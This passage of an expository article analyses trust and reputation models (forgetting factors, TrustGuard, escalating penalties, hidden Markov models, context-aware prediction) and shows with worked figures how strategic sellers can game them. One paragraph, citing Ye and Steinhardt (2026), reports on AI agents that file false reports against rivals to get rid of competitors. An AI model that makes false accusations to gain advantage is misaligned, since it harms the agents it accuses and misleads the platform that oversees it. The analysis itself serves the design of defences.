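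They measure the inaccuracy by combining two things: the gap between the old success rate and the new one, and the uncertainty about the new one. Let a be the old rate, and let the latest batch contain g good outcomes and b bad ones. The accuracy is

1 − √[(a − (g + 1)/(g + b + 2))² + (g + 1)(b + 1)/((g + b + 2)²(g + b + 3))].

If the old rate is 0.9, the accuracy is 0.95 when 45 of the next 50 sales succeed and 0.21 when only 5 do. The buyer averages these scores over time, giving more weight to those based on stronger evidence, and uses the average as the discount on old outcomes.

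Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated service providers. One provider usually performed perfectly but had a bad batch about one time in ten, and the adaptive method predicted its behaviour better than any fixed discount. For another provider, which began performing badly halfway through, a fixed discount with a very short memory was highly accurate but left the buyer with low certainty throughout, even while the provider was steady. Under the adaptive method, certainty grew during the steady period and fell sharply when the behaviour changed, and that drop is a useful warning.

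Neither approach worked for a provider that alternated between two good time steps and two bad ones. The average error was close to 0.5 at every rate of forgetting. A buyer with a long memory always predicts 0.5 and is always off by 0.5, while a buyer who remembers only the last step is exactly right half the time and completely wrong the other half. A buyer who noticed the pattern could have predicted every step, but changing the rate of forgetting doesn't help a buyer notice it.

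Wang and colleagues also collected the ratings of five Amazon sellers, who had between 60 and 452 ratings each. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the adaptive method's average error in predicting the next rating was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the best fixed discount. With only five sellers, that difference means little. A better argument for the adaptive method is that they could find the best fixed discount only by trying them all on the same ratings. Neither method predicted individual ratings well, since an error of 0.34 is more than one star on a five-star scale.

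Wang and colleagues assume that agents don't respond to rewards or penalties. Their method is meant to distinguish good agents from bad ones, and it doesn't give agents a reason to behave well.

### Losing trust faster than gaining it

Forgetting can give a seller with a long good record a reason to keep behaving well. Under the ordinary Beta model, one failed sale after 100 good ones lowers the seller's trust estimate by less than 0.01. With forgetting at r = 0.9, a failure after a long good run lowers it by 0.08. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) recommends forgetting for this reason in networks whose members pass video to one another.

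The same scheme counts bad interactions for longer than good ones. Many designers do something similar, partly because people do. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a social psychology finding that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, but adds that this does not hold under all conditions. It also warns that harsher losses of trust give agents more reason to abandon a damaged identity.

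Forgetting good and bad outcomes at different rates also means that the score no longer estimates the probability of success. Suppose a buyer uses r = 0.9 for successes and r = 0.99 for failures. For a steady seller who succeeds in 90% of sales, S averages 9 and F averages 10, giving an estimate of about 10/21, or 0.48. A buyer who read this as a probability would expect a good seller to fail more than half the time.

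The best-known design of this kind is by Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, who wanted to stop participants in a peer-to-peer network from building up a reputation and then exploiting it. They divide time into intervals. Let R be a participant's average rating in the latest interval and H a summary of its earlier ratings. The trust value is

αR + βH + γ(R − H),

where γ is small when the participant is improving and larger when it is getting worse.

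In one experiment, Srivatsa and colleagues set α to 0.2, β to 0.8, and γ to 0.05 for improvements and 0.2 for declines. If a participant with a perfect history behaves terribly for one interval, its trust value drops from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a participant with a terrible history behaves perfectly for one interval, its value rises from 0 to only 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. They recommend setting γ above β for declines, although they didn't do so in this experiment. Doing so would have pushed the first participant's value below zero.

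The history H can also give more weight to low ratings. One option weights each past interval by 1 divided by its rating, which makes H the harmonic mean of the ratings. With nine intervals rated 1 and one rated 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.91 and the harmonic mean is 0.53. A single bad interval therefore keeps a participant's H low until it drops out of the memory.

Srivatsa and colleagues judged the design by the "cost" of cheating, which is the long-run average of a participant's actual behaviour minus its trust value. A high cost means a cheater must behave well for a long time to gain a little undeserved trust. They simulated a network of 1,024 participants in which the bad ones switched between good and bad behaviour every ten time units. As the memory increased from 5 to 10 to 15 intervals, the cost rose in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02.

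With a plain average, the penalty for alternating between good and bad behaviour was close to zero for every memory length and switching period. The trust value is a weighted average of past behaviour, so its long-run average must equal the long-run average of that behaviour. The extra trust a cheater receives in bad periods balances the trust it lacks in good ones. The same is true of a forgetting factor, apart from the small effect of the imaginary outcomes. By this measure, forgetting alone does not penalise alternation, and any penalty has to come from treating rises and falls differently or from a pessimistic history.

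A long memory helps but needs more storage, so TrustGuard stores recent intervals one by one and older ones as averages over periods of 2, 4, 8 and more intervals. Eight numbers can then cover about 256 intervals. In the simulations, a participant that had behaved badly for 100 time units regained trust within ten when the memory covered only ten intervals. The longer memory prevented such a quick recovery, although a participant can still recover once its bad behaviour is older than the memory covers.

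A penalty larger than the reward can still fail if its size is fixed. Salehi-Abari and White studied a "con-man" who cooperates a fixed number of times, cheats once, and repeats the cycle. They tested him against a rule by Yu and Singh, with trust between −1 and 1 and the penalty set at ten times the reward. When he cheated once after every 20 good acts, the rule still eventually rated him trustworthy. Each good act closes 5% of the remaining distance to full trust, so 20 of them reduce the distance to 36% of what it was. Cheating then doubles it to 72%, so each full cycle brings him closer to full trust.

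The proposed solution makes each offence raise the penalty for the next one and slow down the recovery. It is debatable whether the original rule was wrong, though, because someone who cooperates 20 times out of 21 really does have a success rate of 95%. The rating is misleading only if they save their cheating for the interactions that matter most, since the rule doesn't include the stakes.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) applies escalating penalties to AI agents that can report one another for breaking a platform's rules. Some agents file false reports to get rid of competitors. Each agent has a reliability score of (2 + v)/(3 + v + w), where v is the number of valid reports and w is the total penalty for false ones. The table shows how many of an agent's 300 reports can be false without the agent ending below its starting score of 2/3.

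| Penalty for false reports | False reports possible among 300 |
|---|---|
| 1 each | 100 |
| 3 each | 42 |
| 3 for the first, 6 for the second, 9 for the third, and so on | 9 |

With an escalating penalty, the score of any agent that keeps making false reports at a constant rate eventually approaches zero, even if the agent is honest. One that is mistaken in 10% of its reports falls below its starting score after about 30 reports, and one that is mistaken in 1% does so after about 3,300. The effect of past reports doesn't fade with time, so an agent can recover only by filing more and more valid reports.

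Ye and Steinhardt found that a system with escalating penalties beat one with equal weights in 10 of 12 simulated settings where half the agents were bad. Each simulation lasted only 15 rounds, too short for honest mistakes to add up. The system is also lenient, since a low score reduces the influence of an agent's reports but never removes the agent.

### What a trustee gains by knowing the rule

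Srivatsa and colleagues observe in *TrustGuard* that a cheater who knew the length of the memory would alternate between good and bad behaviour over the same period to keep its losses low. Salehi-Abari and White report in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* that cyclical cheaters can exploit several trust models if they know how the models work. How much these cheaters can gain depends on whether they plan to stay in the system.

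Suppose buyers share their records and deal with a seller only if the estimate is at least 0.7. A seller with 1,000 good sales then starts cheating every buyer. Under the ordinary Beta model, he can cheat 429 times before buyers refuse. With forgetting at r = 0.9, he can cheat only three times, so forgetting works very well against a seller who plans to exploit his reputation and leave.

Forgetting is much weaker against a seller who wants to regain trust. After 1,000 failures in a row, a seller needs 2,335 good sales to reach a trust score of 0.7 under the ordinary model, but only 13 with forgetting at r = 0.9. He would have to find customers for those 13 sales, perhaps by offering very cheap items or using accomplices.

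A seller who knows r can cheat repeatedly without losing his customers. At r = 0.9, he can deliver four orders honestly, cheat on the fifth, and repeat this forever. His estimate will move between 0.71 and 0.78 and never fall below the threshold. If an honest sale of a $50 item earns $5 and cheating earns the full $50, he averages (4 × $5 + $50)/5 = $14 per sale, nearly three times what an honest seller earns. He can earn still more by cheating on the most expensive of every five items.

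A longer memory wouldn't stop the seller from cheating. At r = 0.99 he could cheat on every fourth sale, and under the ordinary model on nearly three in ten. The threshold largely determines how often he can cheat in the long run, and the forgetting factor determines how he has to space out the cheating.

An honest seller whose failures happen at random can have the same 80% success rate as the cheater. At r = 0.9, the honest seller's estimate is below 0.7 about a quarter of the time, because failures sometimes come close together. The cheater's estimate never falls below 0.7, because he spaces his failures evenly. The rule therefore turns customers away only from the honest seller, although both fail equally often.

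Counting each failure three times would force the cheater to cut back from cheating on one sale in five to one in 25. But it would also keep an honest seller with a 90% success rate below the threshold about 40% of the time.

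## How does a hidden Markov model follow a changing agent?

A forgetting factor gives old outcomes less weight but doesn't describe how a seller changes. A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes this change as movement between unseen states, each with its own success rate. The buyer has to infer the seller's current state from the outcomes.

### The parts of the model

In *HMM-based Trust Model*, ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen illustrate the idea with two states, which I label good and bad in the table only for convenience.

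| Current state | Chance that the sale succeeds | Chance of being in the good state at the next sale | Chance of being in the bad state at the next sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The first column of numbers holds the outcome probabilities, and the other two form the transition matrix. The model also needs starting probabilities, here 0.5 for each state. A good spell lasts ten sales on average, and a bad one lasts a little over eight. In the long run, the seller is in the good state for 0.12/(0.10 + 0.12), or 55%, of sales, and 54% of all sales succeed.

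"Markov" means that the seller's next state depends only on the current one, not on what happened before or how long the seller has been in that state.

A state can represent an agent's condition instead of its motive. ElSalamouny (2011), in *Probabilistic trust models in network security*, describes a server that is either secure or compromised, and either has enough computing power or is overloaded, which gives four states. From one interaction to the next, a secure server has a 10% chance of being compromised, and one with enough computing power has a 20% chance of becoming overloaded. If these events are independent, a server with neither problem stays that way with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

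With only one state there is nothing to switch to, so the model reduces to the fixed success rate that the Beta model assumes.

### From outcomes to a trust estimate

A buyer who knows all the numbers in the table can estimate the seller's current state from the outcomes. This is called filtering, and it takes three steps per sale. Let g be the probability, just before a sale, that the seller is in the good state.

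The trust estimate is T = 0.95g + 0.05(1 − g).

After the sale, Bayes' theorem gives the probability u that the seller was in the good state during it: u = 0.95g/T after a success, and u = 0.05g/(1 − T) after a failure.

The seller may then switch, so the value of g for the next sale is 0.90u + 0.12(1 − u).

At the start, g and T are both 0.5. If the first sale succeeds, u is 0.475/0.5 = 0.95, the new g is 0.861, and the trust estimate rises to 0.825. After a few more successes, g settles at 0.895 and the estimate at 0.856. No run of successes can raise the estimate above 0.86, because even a seller who is certainly in the good state has a 0.10 chance of leaving it before the next sale, which gives 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

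Now a sale fails. The calculation is

u = 0.05 × 0.895 ÷ (1 − 0.856) = 0.31

g = 0.90 × 0.31 + 0.12 × 0.69 = 0.362

T = 0.95 × 0.362 + 0.05 × 0.638 = 0.376.

A second failure gives

u = 0.05 × 0.362 ÷ (1 − 0.376) = 0.029

g = 0.90 × 0.029 + 0.12 × 0.971 = 0.143

T = 0.95 × 0.143 + 0.05 × 0.857 = 0.178.

The table adds three successes after that.

| Latest outcome | Probability that the seller was in the good state during that sale | Probability of the good state at the next sale | Trust estimate |
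|---|---|---|---|
| Success, after many others | 0.994 | 0.895 | 0.856 |
| Failure | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.376 |
| Failure | 0.029 | 0.143 | 0.178 |
| Success | 0.760 | 0.713 | 0.691 |
| Success | 0.979 | 0.884 | 0.845 |
| Success | 0.993 | 0.895 | 0.855 |

One failure has such a large effect because it is 19 times as likely in the bad state as in the good one. Before the failure, the odds are about 8.5 to 1 that the seller is in the good state. The failure divides those odds by 19, so they are now more than 2 to 1 that the seller has switched to the bad state. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the same failure would lower the estimate by only 0.08.

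There is still a 31% chance that the failure was bad luck. The next sale will succeed with probability 0.86 if it was, and 0.16 if the seller has switched. The estimate of 0.38 is the correct average, but it is far from both probabilities. A buyer who deals only with sellers above 0.7 would turn this one away after every unlucky failure, and one sale in twenty fails in the good state. If the next sale succeeds, though, the estimate goes back to 0.80.

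How quickly the buyer should react depends on how often sellers change. If the switching probabilities were ten times smaller, 0.01 and 0.012, a long good run would give an estimate of 0.94. One failure would lower it to 0.79 and a second to 0.24. The second failure now lowers the estimate more than the first, because two in a row are hard to explain as bad luck. A forgetting factor can't produce this pattern, because the first failure after a long good run always lowers its estimate the most, and each further failure lowers it less.

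The forward algorithm does the same calculation without rescaling the probabilities after each sale. For each state j, it keeps a number αₜ(j), the probability of seeing the first t outcomes and ending in state j. The next number is

αₜ₊₁(j) = [sum over i of αₜ(i) × the chance of moving from i to j] × the chance of the new outcome in state j.

After one success, α is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for the good state and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for the bad one. After a second success, α is (0.475 × 0.90 + 0.025 × 0.12) × 0.95 = 0.409 for the good state and (0.475 × 0.10 + 0.025 × 0.88) × 0.05 = 0.003 for the bad one. The total, 0.412, is the probability of two successes in a row. Dividing it by 0.5, the probability of the first success, gives 0.825 again.

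The direct method, which adds up the probabilities of every possible sequence of the two states, is impractical for long records. For twenty sales, it takes about 42 million additions and multiplications, whereas the forward algorithm takes 154.

### Learning the numbers from a record

In practice nobody gives the buyer the table. ElSalamouny and his co-authors choose the numbers that make the seller's actual record as probable as possible, a method known as maximum likelihood. If the buyer could see the states, this would be a matter of counting switches and successes. The Baum-Welch algorithm replaces the unknown counts with expected ones. It starts from a guess, uses that guess to calculate how probable each state was at each sale, and then sets

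- each starting probability to the probability of that state at the first sale,
- each switching probability to the expected number of such switches, divided by the expected number of times the seller was in the original state with another sale to come,
- each success rate to the expected number of successes in that state, divided by the expected number of sales in it.

It then repeats the process with the new numbers.

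In this example, the record is two successes followed by two failures, and the earlier table serves as the guess. The buyer needs the outcomes before and after a past sale to judge the state at that sale. The algorithm therefore combines the forward numbers with a backward pass, which gives the probability of all later outcomes given each possible state. The probabilities of the good state at the four sales are 0.97, 0.94, 0.07 and 0.03.

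The first three of these sales have another sale after them, so the expected number of chances to leave the good state is 0.97 + 0.94 + 0.07 = 1.98. The expected number of switches from good to bad is 0.96, so the new probability of that switch is 0.96/1.98, or 0.48, up from 0.10. The probability of switching back falls from 0.12 to 0.01, while the two success rates hardly change. The probability of the whole record rises from 0.04 to 0.22.

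With further rounds, the probability approaches 0.25. In the resulting model, a good seller turns bad half the time and never recovers. This fits the four sales very well, but four sales are too little evidence for such a strong conclusion. The Beta model includes two imaginary outcomes to prevent this kind of overconfidence. Plain maximum likelihood has no equivalent, so with one state and three successful sales, it estimates the success rate as exactly 1.

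A round of Baum-Welch never makes the record less probable, but the process may stop at a local optimum, a set of numbers that makes the record more probable than any similar set does but less probable than some very different set would. It can also get stuck at the first guess. If the buyer starts by giving both states a success rate of 0.5 and making every switch equally likely, the outcomes contain no information about the state, so each round returns the same numbers and the probability of the four-sale record stays at 0.06.

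The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the best result. ElSalamouny warns that this takes a lot of computing, because a model in which every state can lead to every other has many parameters to estimate. With success and failure as the only outcomes, a model with n states has n² + n − 1 parameters, which is five for two states and 19 for four.

### Why the best-fitting model should also predict well

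Making the past record probable is not obviously the same as predicting the next sale well. ElSalamouny and colleagues argue that on long records the two coincide. They measure error by relative entropy. If the true probability of success is p and the estimate is q, the relative entropy is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The relative entropy is zero only if the estimate is exactly right. When p is 0.9, an estimate of 0.8 gives 0.04 and an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.37. An estimate of 1 makes it infinite, because the buyer has ruled out something that can happen.

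The expected error is C − H. C is the average log-probability of the next outcome for someone who knows the seller's true model and current state. H is the same average for a buyer who has only the record and a fitted model. The choice of fitted model doesn't affect C, so the buyer minimises the error by making H as large as possible.

The probability of a record under a model is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, each calculated from the outcomes before it. The logarithm of this product, divided by the number of outcomes, is therefore the average log-probability of the outcomes when each is predicted one step ahead. Baum and Petrie proved in 1966 that this average approaches H, with probability 1, as the record grows. So the model that makes a long enough record most probable also has the largest H, and therefore the smallest expected error.

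The theorem's conditions are fairly strict. The seller must behave like an HMM that is ergodic, meaning that every state can eventually lead to every other and the states don't follow a fixed cycle. Every switching probability in the fitted model must be above zero. The record must be long, though the theorem gives no minimum length. The buyer must also have found the overall best fit, which Baum-Welch doesn't guarantee.

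Even then, the result is only the best model with the chosen number of states, and it may be a poor one. The true model would also have some error, because the buyer can't see the seller's state.

A seller who turns dishonest for good, or who never changes, violates the condition that every state can lead to every other. ElSalamouny and his co-authors point out that the record of a seller who never changes shows only one of the possible states. A buyer who has seen a seller make a thousand sales, all honest, has no data on how the seller would behave in a bad state or how often that state would begin.

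### Taking account of time

The model so far moves one step per sale, whether the next sale comes a minute or a year later. Moe, Helvik and Knapskog, in *Comparison of the Beta and the Hidden Markov Models of Trust*, instead let the state change in continuous time, at rates given by a matrix Λ. When δ units of time have passed since the last observation, the matrix exponential e^(Λδ) gives the probabilities of moving between states, including through several unseen switches.

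In most of their simulations there are two states, trusted and untrusted, each lasting 100 time units on average. The probability that the trustee is in the other state after a gap of δ is then

½(1 − e^(−2δ/100)),

which is 1% after one time unit, 20% after 25 and 43% after 100.

In one of their scenarios, a malicious agent takes over a trustee and stays quiet for a while to benefit from the old reputation. The trustee produces nine good outcomes and one bad one, then nothing for 25 time units, then a run of bad outcomes. In these simulations, a trusted agent gives a good outcome 80% of the time and an untrusted one 20%. With those settings, the probability of the trusted state is 0.95 after the first bad outcome. If another bad outcome followed one time unit later, the probability would fall to 0.80. After the silence, it has fallen to 0.77, and the next bad outcome lowers it to 0.46.

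Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths needed a separate rule to make trust fade without contact, but in a hidden Markov model the fading follows from the switching rates. This fading also helps cheats, because an agent whose probability of being trusted has fallen to 0.02 can do nothing for 100 time units and return with a probability of 0.44.

Moe and colleagues use the probability that the agent is in the trusted state as the score, rather than the probability of a good outcome. In these simulations, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 0.79 that the next outcome will be good. They compare this to the difference between a person who is 70% honest and one we are 70% sure is completely honest.

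The model treats reports from other agents as a separate, less reliable kind of observation. A good outcome that the trustor sees for itself multiplies the odds of the trusted state by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A positive recommendation would multiply the odds by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 if recommendations were right 60% of the time in either state. Moe and her co-authors suggest that a trustor could learn a separate reliability for each recommender from that recommender's past reports.

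They chose the rates and reliabilities for their comparison by hand. *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version by Moe that has a third, neutral state, and in which the trustor learns these values with the Baum-Welch algorithm.

### Quality that drifts

A seller's quality may decline gradually, as when packing gets slightly sloppier every week, rather than jump between two states. *A Probabilistic Model for Trust and Reputation* (Vogiatzis, MacGillivray and Chli, 2010) replaces the short list of states with a hidden number y, the seller's quality, which can take any value. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), so a quality of 0 gives 0.5 and a quality of 2.2 gives 0.9. After each sale, y changes by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ.

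With τ = 0.15, a typical downward step lowers a success rate of 0.90 to 0.886. After 100 sales, the combined standard deviation of the steps is 0.15 × √100 = 1.5, and a fall of that size would lower the rate from 0.90 to 0.67.

Filtering works as before, except that the buyer keeps a distribution for y. The integrals have no exact formula, so Vogiatzis and colleagues divide the range of y into small intervals and add up the probabilities. They learn τ with a version of Baum-Welch that sets τ² to the expected average of the squared steps. On 500 simulated outcomes from a seller with τ = 0.15, their estimate started at 1, fell to 0.455 after 16 rounds and settled at 0.140 within 250. For a seller whose quality never changed, the estimate was close to zero, the value at which the model's success rate is fixed.

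This model has only one number to learn, which is an advantage over the two-state model's five, but it makes sudden changes nearly impossible. A drop in the success rate from 0.95 to 0.60 lowers y by about 2.5, which is 17 times the typical step when τ is 0.15. If the buyer knew the exact path of y over 500 sales, and y changed only once, by this drop, the averaging would give τ = 0.11. The model would represent one abrupt change as constant small ones, so the estimate would fluctuate more than necessary before and after the drop, and lag behind the drop itself.

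Vogiatzis and his co-authors tested their drifting model on a provider that switched from bad to good halfway through, and it followed the change after a period of uncertainty. By contrast, the two-state model can represent a sudden switch exactly if its success rates are right, but during a slow decline it can only move the buyer's belief from one fixed rate towards the other. ElSalamouny's consistency argument doesn't cover the drifting model, because y has infinitely many possible values and never settles into a long-run pattern.

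### How many states does a seller have?

Baum-Welch can't choose the number of states, because the buyer must set it before running the algorithm. Using too few states can be badly misleading. Consider a seller whose success rate is always 0.5, and a buyer who uses Moe's two states with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Starting from even odds, three successes in a row raise the probability of the trusted state to 0.98, and three failures in a row lower it to 0.02. Both kinds of run often happen by chance, so the probability swings between extremes although the seller never changes. The Beta model would be much better for this seller.

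Extra states can also capture regular patterns. For example, Wang and colleagues' alternating provider repeats two good time steps and then two bad ones. In a model with one good state and one bad state, each state is followed by a switch half the time, so the trust estimate stays at 0.5. A model with four states in a ring (first good step, second good step, first bad step, second bad step) would predict every outcome. The consistency argument excludes fixed cycles like this ring, but Baum-Welch might still find it.

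More states always fit the record at least as well, so the buyer needs a criterion for when to stop adding them. ElSalamouny describes two standard ones. Both take the logarithm of the record's probability under the best fit and subtract a penalty for each number in the model. The penalty is 1 in the Akaike criterion and half the logarithm of the record's length in the Bayesian one. Going from two states to four adds 14 numbers. With 300 outcomes, the log-probability would have to rise by at least 14 to justify the extra states under the Akaike criterion and by at least 40 under the Bayesian one.

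The drawback is that the buyer has to run Baum-Welch separately for each number of states. Stolcke and Omohundro's method instead starts with one state for each outcome in the record and merges pairs of states as long as the gain in simplicity outweighs the loss of fit. It too can stop at a local optimum.

In their experiments, ElSalamouny and his co-authors fitted two-state models to the four-state system they had used to study forgetting. They did this for simplicity, but it is also a realistic test, since a buyer will rarely know the right number of states.

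### Is there enough data on each seller?

I doubt that most buyers have it, and Parhizkar and colleagues name sparse data as a major problem for these models.

The switching probability is hard to estimate because the buyer has few switches to learn from. If a seller had changed twice in 100 sales, and the buyer knew exactly when, a 95% confidence interval for the switching probability would still run from about 0.2% to 7%. A real buyer also has to infer when the switches happened, which adds uncertainty. Parhizkar and her co-authors also report an objection by Liu and Datta that HMMs built on past outcomes work badly when a trustee changes rarely.

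A buyer who deals with the seller only now and then has a further difficulty, because the seller keeps changing in between. ElSalamouny works out what such a buyer sees. If A is the transition matrix per interaction and the buyer accounts for a fraction p of the seller's interactions, chosen at random, the transition matrix from one of the buyer's own interactions to the next is

pA[I − (1 − p)A]⁻¹,

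where I is the identity matrix. For the seller in the first table and a buyer who makes one purchase in ten, the chance of finding that a good seller has turned bad by the next purchase is 34%, compared with 10% from one sale to the next. This buyer's trust estimate can never exceed 0.65, even after an unbroken run of successes.

Buyers see the same transition matrix if they purchase equally often, so they can learn from each other's records. ElSalamouny proposes choosing the model that maximises the log-probability per outcome, averaged over buyers, and proves that this average estimates H at least as accurately as any single buyer's record. Oddly, this gives every buyer's record the same weight, so an outcome in a record of five counts ten times as much as one in a record of fifty. A site that logs all of a seller's sales in order doesn't need this method, because it already has one long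 record.

*An HMM-based reputation model* describes how to combine reports about a trustee from several sources into one approximate model of its behaviour. Such reports may be false. Vogiatzis and his co-authors treat an adviser's honest opinion as a noisy measurement of the seller's quality y and a dishonest one as a random number. The buyer estimates how often each adviser is honest by comparing the adviser's opinions with its own experience of the same sellers.

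### Do sellers switch at constant rates?

In the two-state example, a good seller has a 10% chance of turning bad before the next sale, no matter how long it has been good. Moe's model has the same property in continuous time. This assumption is reasonable for accidents such as a hacked account, but less so for a seller whose contract with a good supplier runs for exactly a year or whose deliveries fail every December.

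Semi-Markov models relax the assumption by letting the chance of a switch depend on how long the current state has lasted. *Tractable Latent State Inference for Hidden Continuous-Time semi-Markov Chains Supplement* derives forward and backward equations for such models. These models have even more to estimate from the same few switches, so they suit a buyer who already knows something about the timing, such as the length of the contract.

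A more serious problem is that the switching probabilities don't depend on anything the buyer does. ElSalamouny limits his analysis to trustees whose behaviour depends only on their internal state and not on who they are dealing with, and gives anonymous transactions as a case where this is plausible. But Moe and her co-authors write that denying service to untrusted users gives them a reason to behave well. If that is true, the users' switching probabilities depend on the trustor's policy, and the model's constant probabilities are wrong.

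A strategic seller can exploit this. Suppose buyers use the two-state example and require a trust estimate of at least 0.7. A seller with a long good record cheats once, and the estimate drops to 0.38. One successful sale then brings it back to 0.80, because in this model a success soon after a failure is good evidence that the seller has switched back. That sale could be of a phone case to an accomplice. If he keeps alternating, the estimate settles at about 0.77 before every fraud, even though the true chance of success is then zero. By comparison, a forgetting factor of 0.9 would require him to deliver four honest orders for each fraud.

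Running Baum-Welch on his record would expose the alternation, since the new switching probabilities would be close to 1, but he could then change the pattern. Recording the price of each item would help more, because a phone case and a camera count the same in a model that contains only successes and failures.

A buyer who refuses to deal with a seller also stops getting first-hand information about him. In a model that moves one step per sale, the estimate for a refused seller stays at 0.38 until somebody else buys from him and reports the result. In Moe's model, the estimate drifts back towards the long-run average, and the buyer eventually tries again. This second chance benefits sellers who have really improved, but also those who were just waiting for the buyer to return.

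## What does the context of a transaction add to the record of outcomes?

Suppose a seller has completed 95 cheap sales without a problem but has failed in four of five expensive ones. The overall record is 96 successes in 100 sales, and the Beta model gives an estimate of 97/102, or 0.95. But a buyer who wants the seller's $1,000 camera should care mostly about the expensive sales, and only 20% of those succeeded.

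Neither forgetting factors nor hidden Markov models (HMMs) that include only outcomes solve this problem, because both depend on when the failures happened and ignore what the seller was selling. If the four failures are far apart, the estimate dips after each one, recovers over the cheap sales that follow, and will probably be high again by the time the seller lists another camera.

All four failures in the 100 sales were among the five expensive ones. If price made no difference, the probability of this would be about one in 800,000, so the buyer can be almost certain that price, or something that goes with it, matters. How much it matters is far less clear. For the five expensive sales alone, the Beta model estimates the probability of success at 2/7, or 29%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 64%.

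Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, call this weakness "value imbalance" and measure the profit from exploiting it. In their simulated marketplace, 250 sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping up a minimum ratio of honest sales to dishonest ones. When buyers used the Beta model, these sellers made 26% more profit than honest sellers. Under three other trust systems, they made between 46% and 125% more. They did worse than honest sellers, making about a third of the profit, only under a system that changes a seller's standing in proportion to the value of each sale.

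Weighting outcomes by value is easy, but it still produces a single number. If the cheap items cost $20 each and the expensive ones $1,000, the seller in the example has delivered $2,900 worth of goods out of $6,900, or 42%. This figure is a useful warning for the camera buyer, but it would also put off someone who wants a $20 phone case, which this seller has always delivered.

Rettinger, Nickles and Tresp argue in *Statistical relational learning of trust* (2010) that trust is best expressed as a relation between the trustee and the situation. The simplest way to apply this idea is to keep a separate record for each kind of situation. *ReputationPro* (2013) describes a system that calculates separate trust values for each seller across different product categories, price ranges and time periods. The seller in the example would have an estimate of 0.99 for cheap items and 0.29 for expensive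 ones.

### Predicting from similar sales

Keeping a separate record for cheap transactions requires someone to decide which prices count as cheap. Liu and Datta avoided this in their 2011 paper, *A Trust Prediction Approach Capturing Agents' Dynamic Behavior*, by measuring how similar the coming transaction is to each past one and basing the estimate on the outcomes of the similar ones. In their 2012 paper, they describe the earlier method as using the single past transaction with the most similar context, and say its main limitation is that it relies heavily on the sequence of past transactions.

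Using a single past sale also makes the prediction all or nothing. If the new camera is closest in price to the one expensive item that arrived, the buyer expects success. Averaging over the five most similar sales gives 20%. Averaging over twenty gives 80%, because the fifteen added sales are of cheap items that all arrived. The buyer has to choose how many sales to use, much as they would choose a forgetting factor, since using few makes the estimate erratic and using many brings in irrelevant evidence. They also have to decide whether the new camera is more similar to a camera at half the price or to a watch at the same price.

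*Multi-dimensional e-commerce trust evaluation method* (Alsharif, Dahal and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simpler rule to prevent value imbalance. Half of the score depends on how many similar products the seller has sold, and the other half on price. For a familiar product, the price score is 1 if the new price is within the range of the seller's past prices, and it falls to 0 once the price is 10% above the highest of them. If a seller has never charged more than $50, an item at $52.50 scores 0.5 on price and a $1,000 camera scores 0.

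This would stop a seller who jumps straight from phone cases to cameras. But the formulas include only the number and price of past sales, not their outcomes. The seller in the example has already charged $1,000, so another camera at that price would get the full price score despite the four failures. A cheat could also raise his prices by 5% at a time and get from $50 to $1,000 in 62 sales without ever scoring below 0.5 on price.

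### Liu and Datta's hidden Markov model

In an ordinary HMM of trust, the state is hidden and the outcomes are the observations. In Liu and Datta's 2012 model, the possible outcomes, such as good, medium and bad, are the states, and the features of the transaction are the observations. This setup is sensible because the buyer can see the price and the seller's profile before a sale, but not the outcome. Liu and Datta list many possible features, including how long the seller has been on the site, the average delivery time, the number of bidders, and social ties between the seller and other users.

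They choose among these features by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If pⱼ is the fraction of past sales with outcome j, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

Entropy = −(sum over j of pⱼ log₂ pⱼ).

The gain of a feature is

Gain = Entropy(all sales) − sum over v of [share of sales with value v × Entropy(sales with value v)],

where v runs over the values of the feature, or over intervals if the feature is continuous.

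In the example, the entropy of all 100 sales is 0.242. The entropy of the cheap sales is zero because they all succeeded, and that of the expensive ones is 0.722. Splitting the sales by price leaves 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.722 = 0.036, so the gain is 0.206, or 85% of the original uncertainty. The order number would have a higher gain, 0.242, but would be useless for predicting the next sale. Its gain is high only because every sale has a different number, and a group of one sale has no uncertainty. Designers therefore have to leave out such features or group their values into a few intervals.

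Liu and Datta keep the features with the highest gain and combine them by multiple discriminant analysis. This method finds weighted sums of the features that differ as much as possible between outcomes, relative to how much they vary within each outcome. When the only outcomes are success and failure, there is one such sum. Suppose failed sales average two standard deviations above successful ones in price and one standard deviation above them in the number of items in stock, and the two features are unrelated within each group. The best sum gives price twice the weight of stock and separates the group averages by √5 (about 2.2) standard deviations.

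Discriminant analysis can discard a feature chosen for its high information gain, because it compares averages. If sales of unusually cheap and unusually expensive items both tend to fail, failed and successful sales may have the same average price. Price could then have a high information gain and still get a weight of zero.

The rest of the learning is mostly counting. A sale's state is no longer hidden once somebody has rated it, so the model doesn't need the Baum-Welch algorithm. Let A(i, j) be the fraction of sales with outcome i after which the next sale had outcome j, and let B(j, f) be the fraction of sales with outcome j that had context f. The forward algorithm then runs as in an ordinary HMM, but its observations are the contexts of all past sales and of the coming one instead of outcomes. It gives the probability of each outcome at the coming sale, and Liu and Datta predict the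 most probable one. A camera buyer would do better to look at the probability itself, because the model predicts success even when the chance of it is only 51%.

### Why ignoring known outcomes is costly

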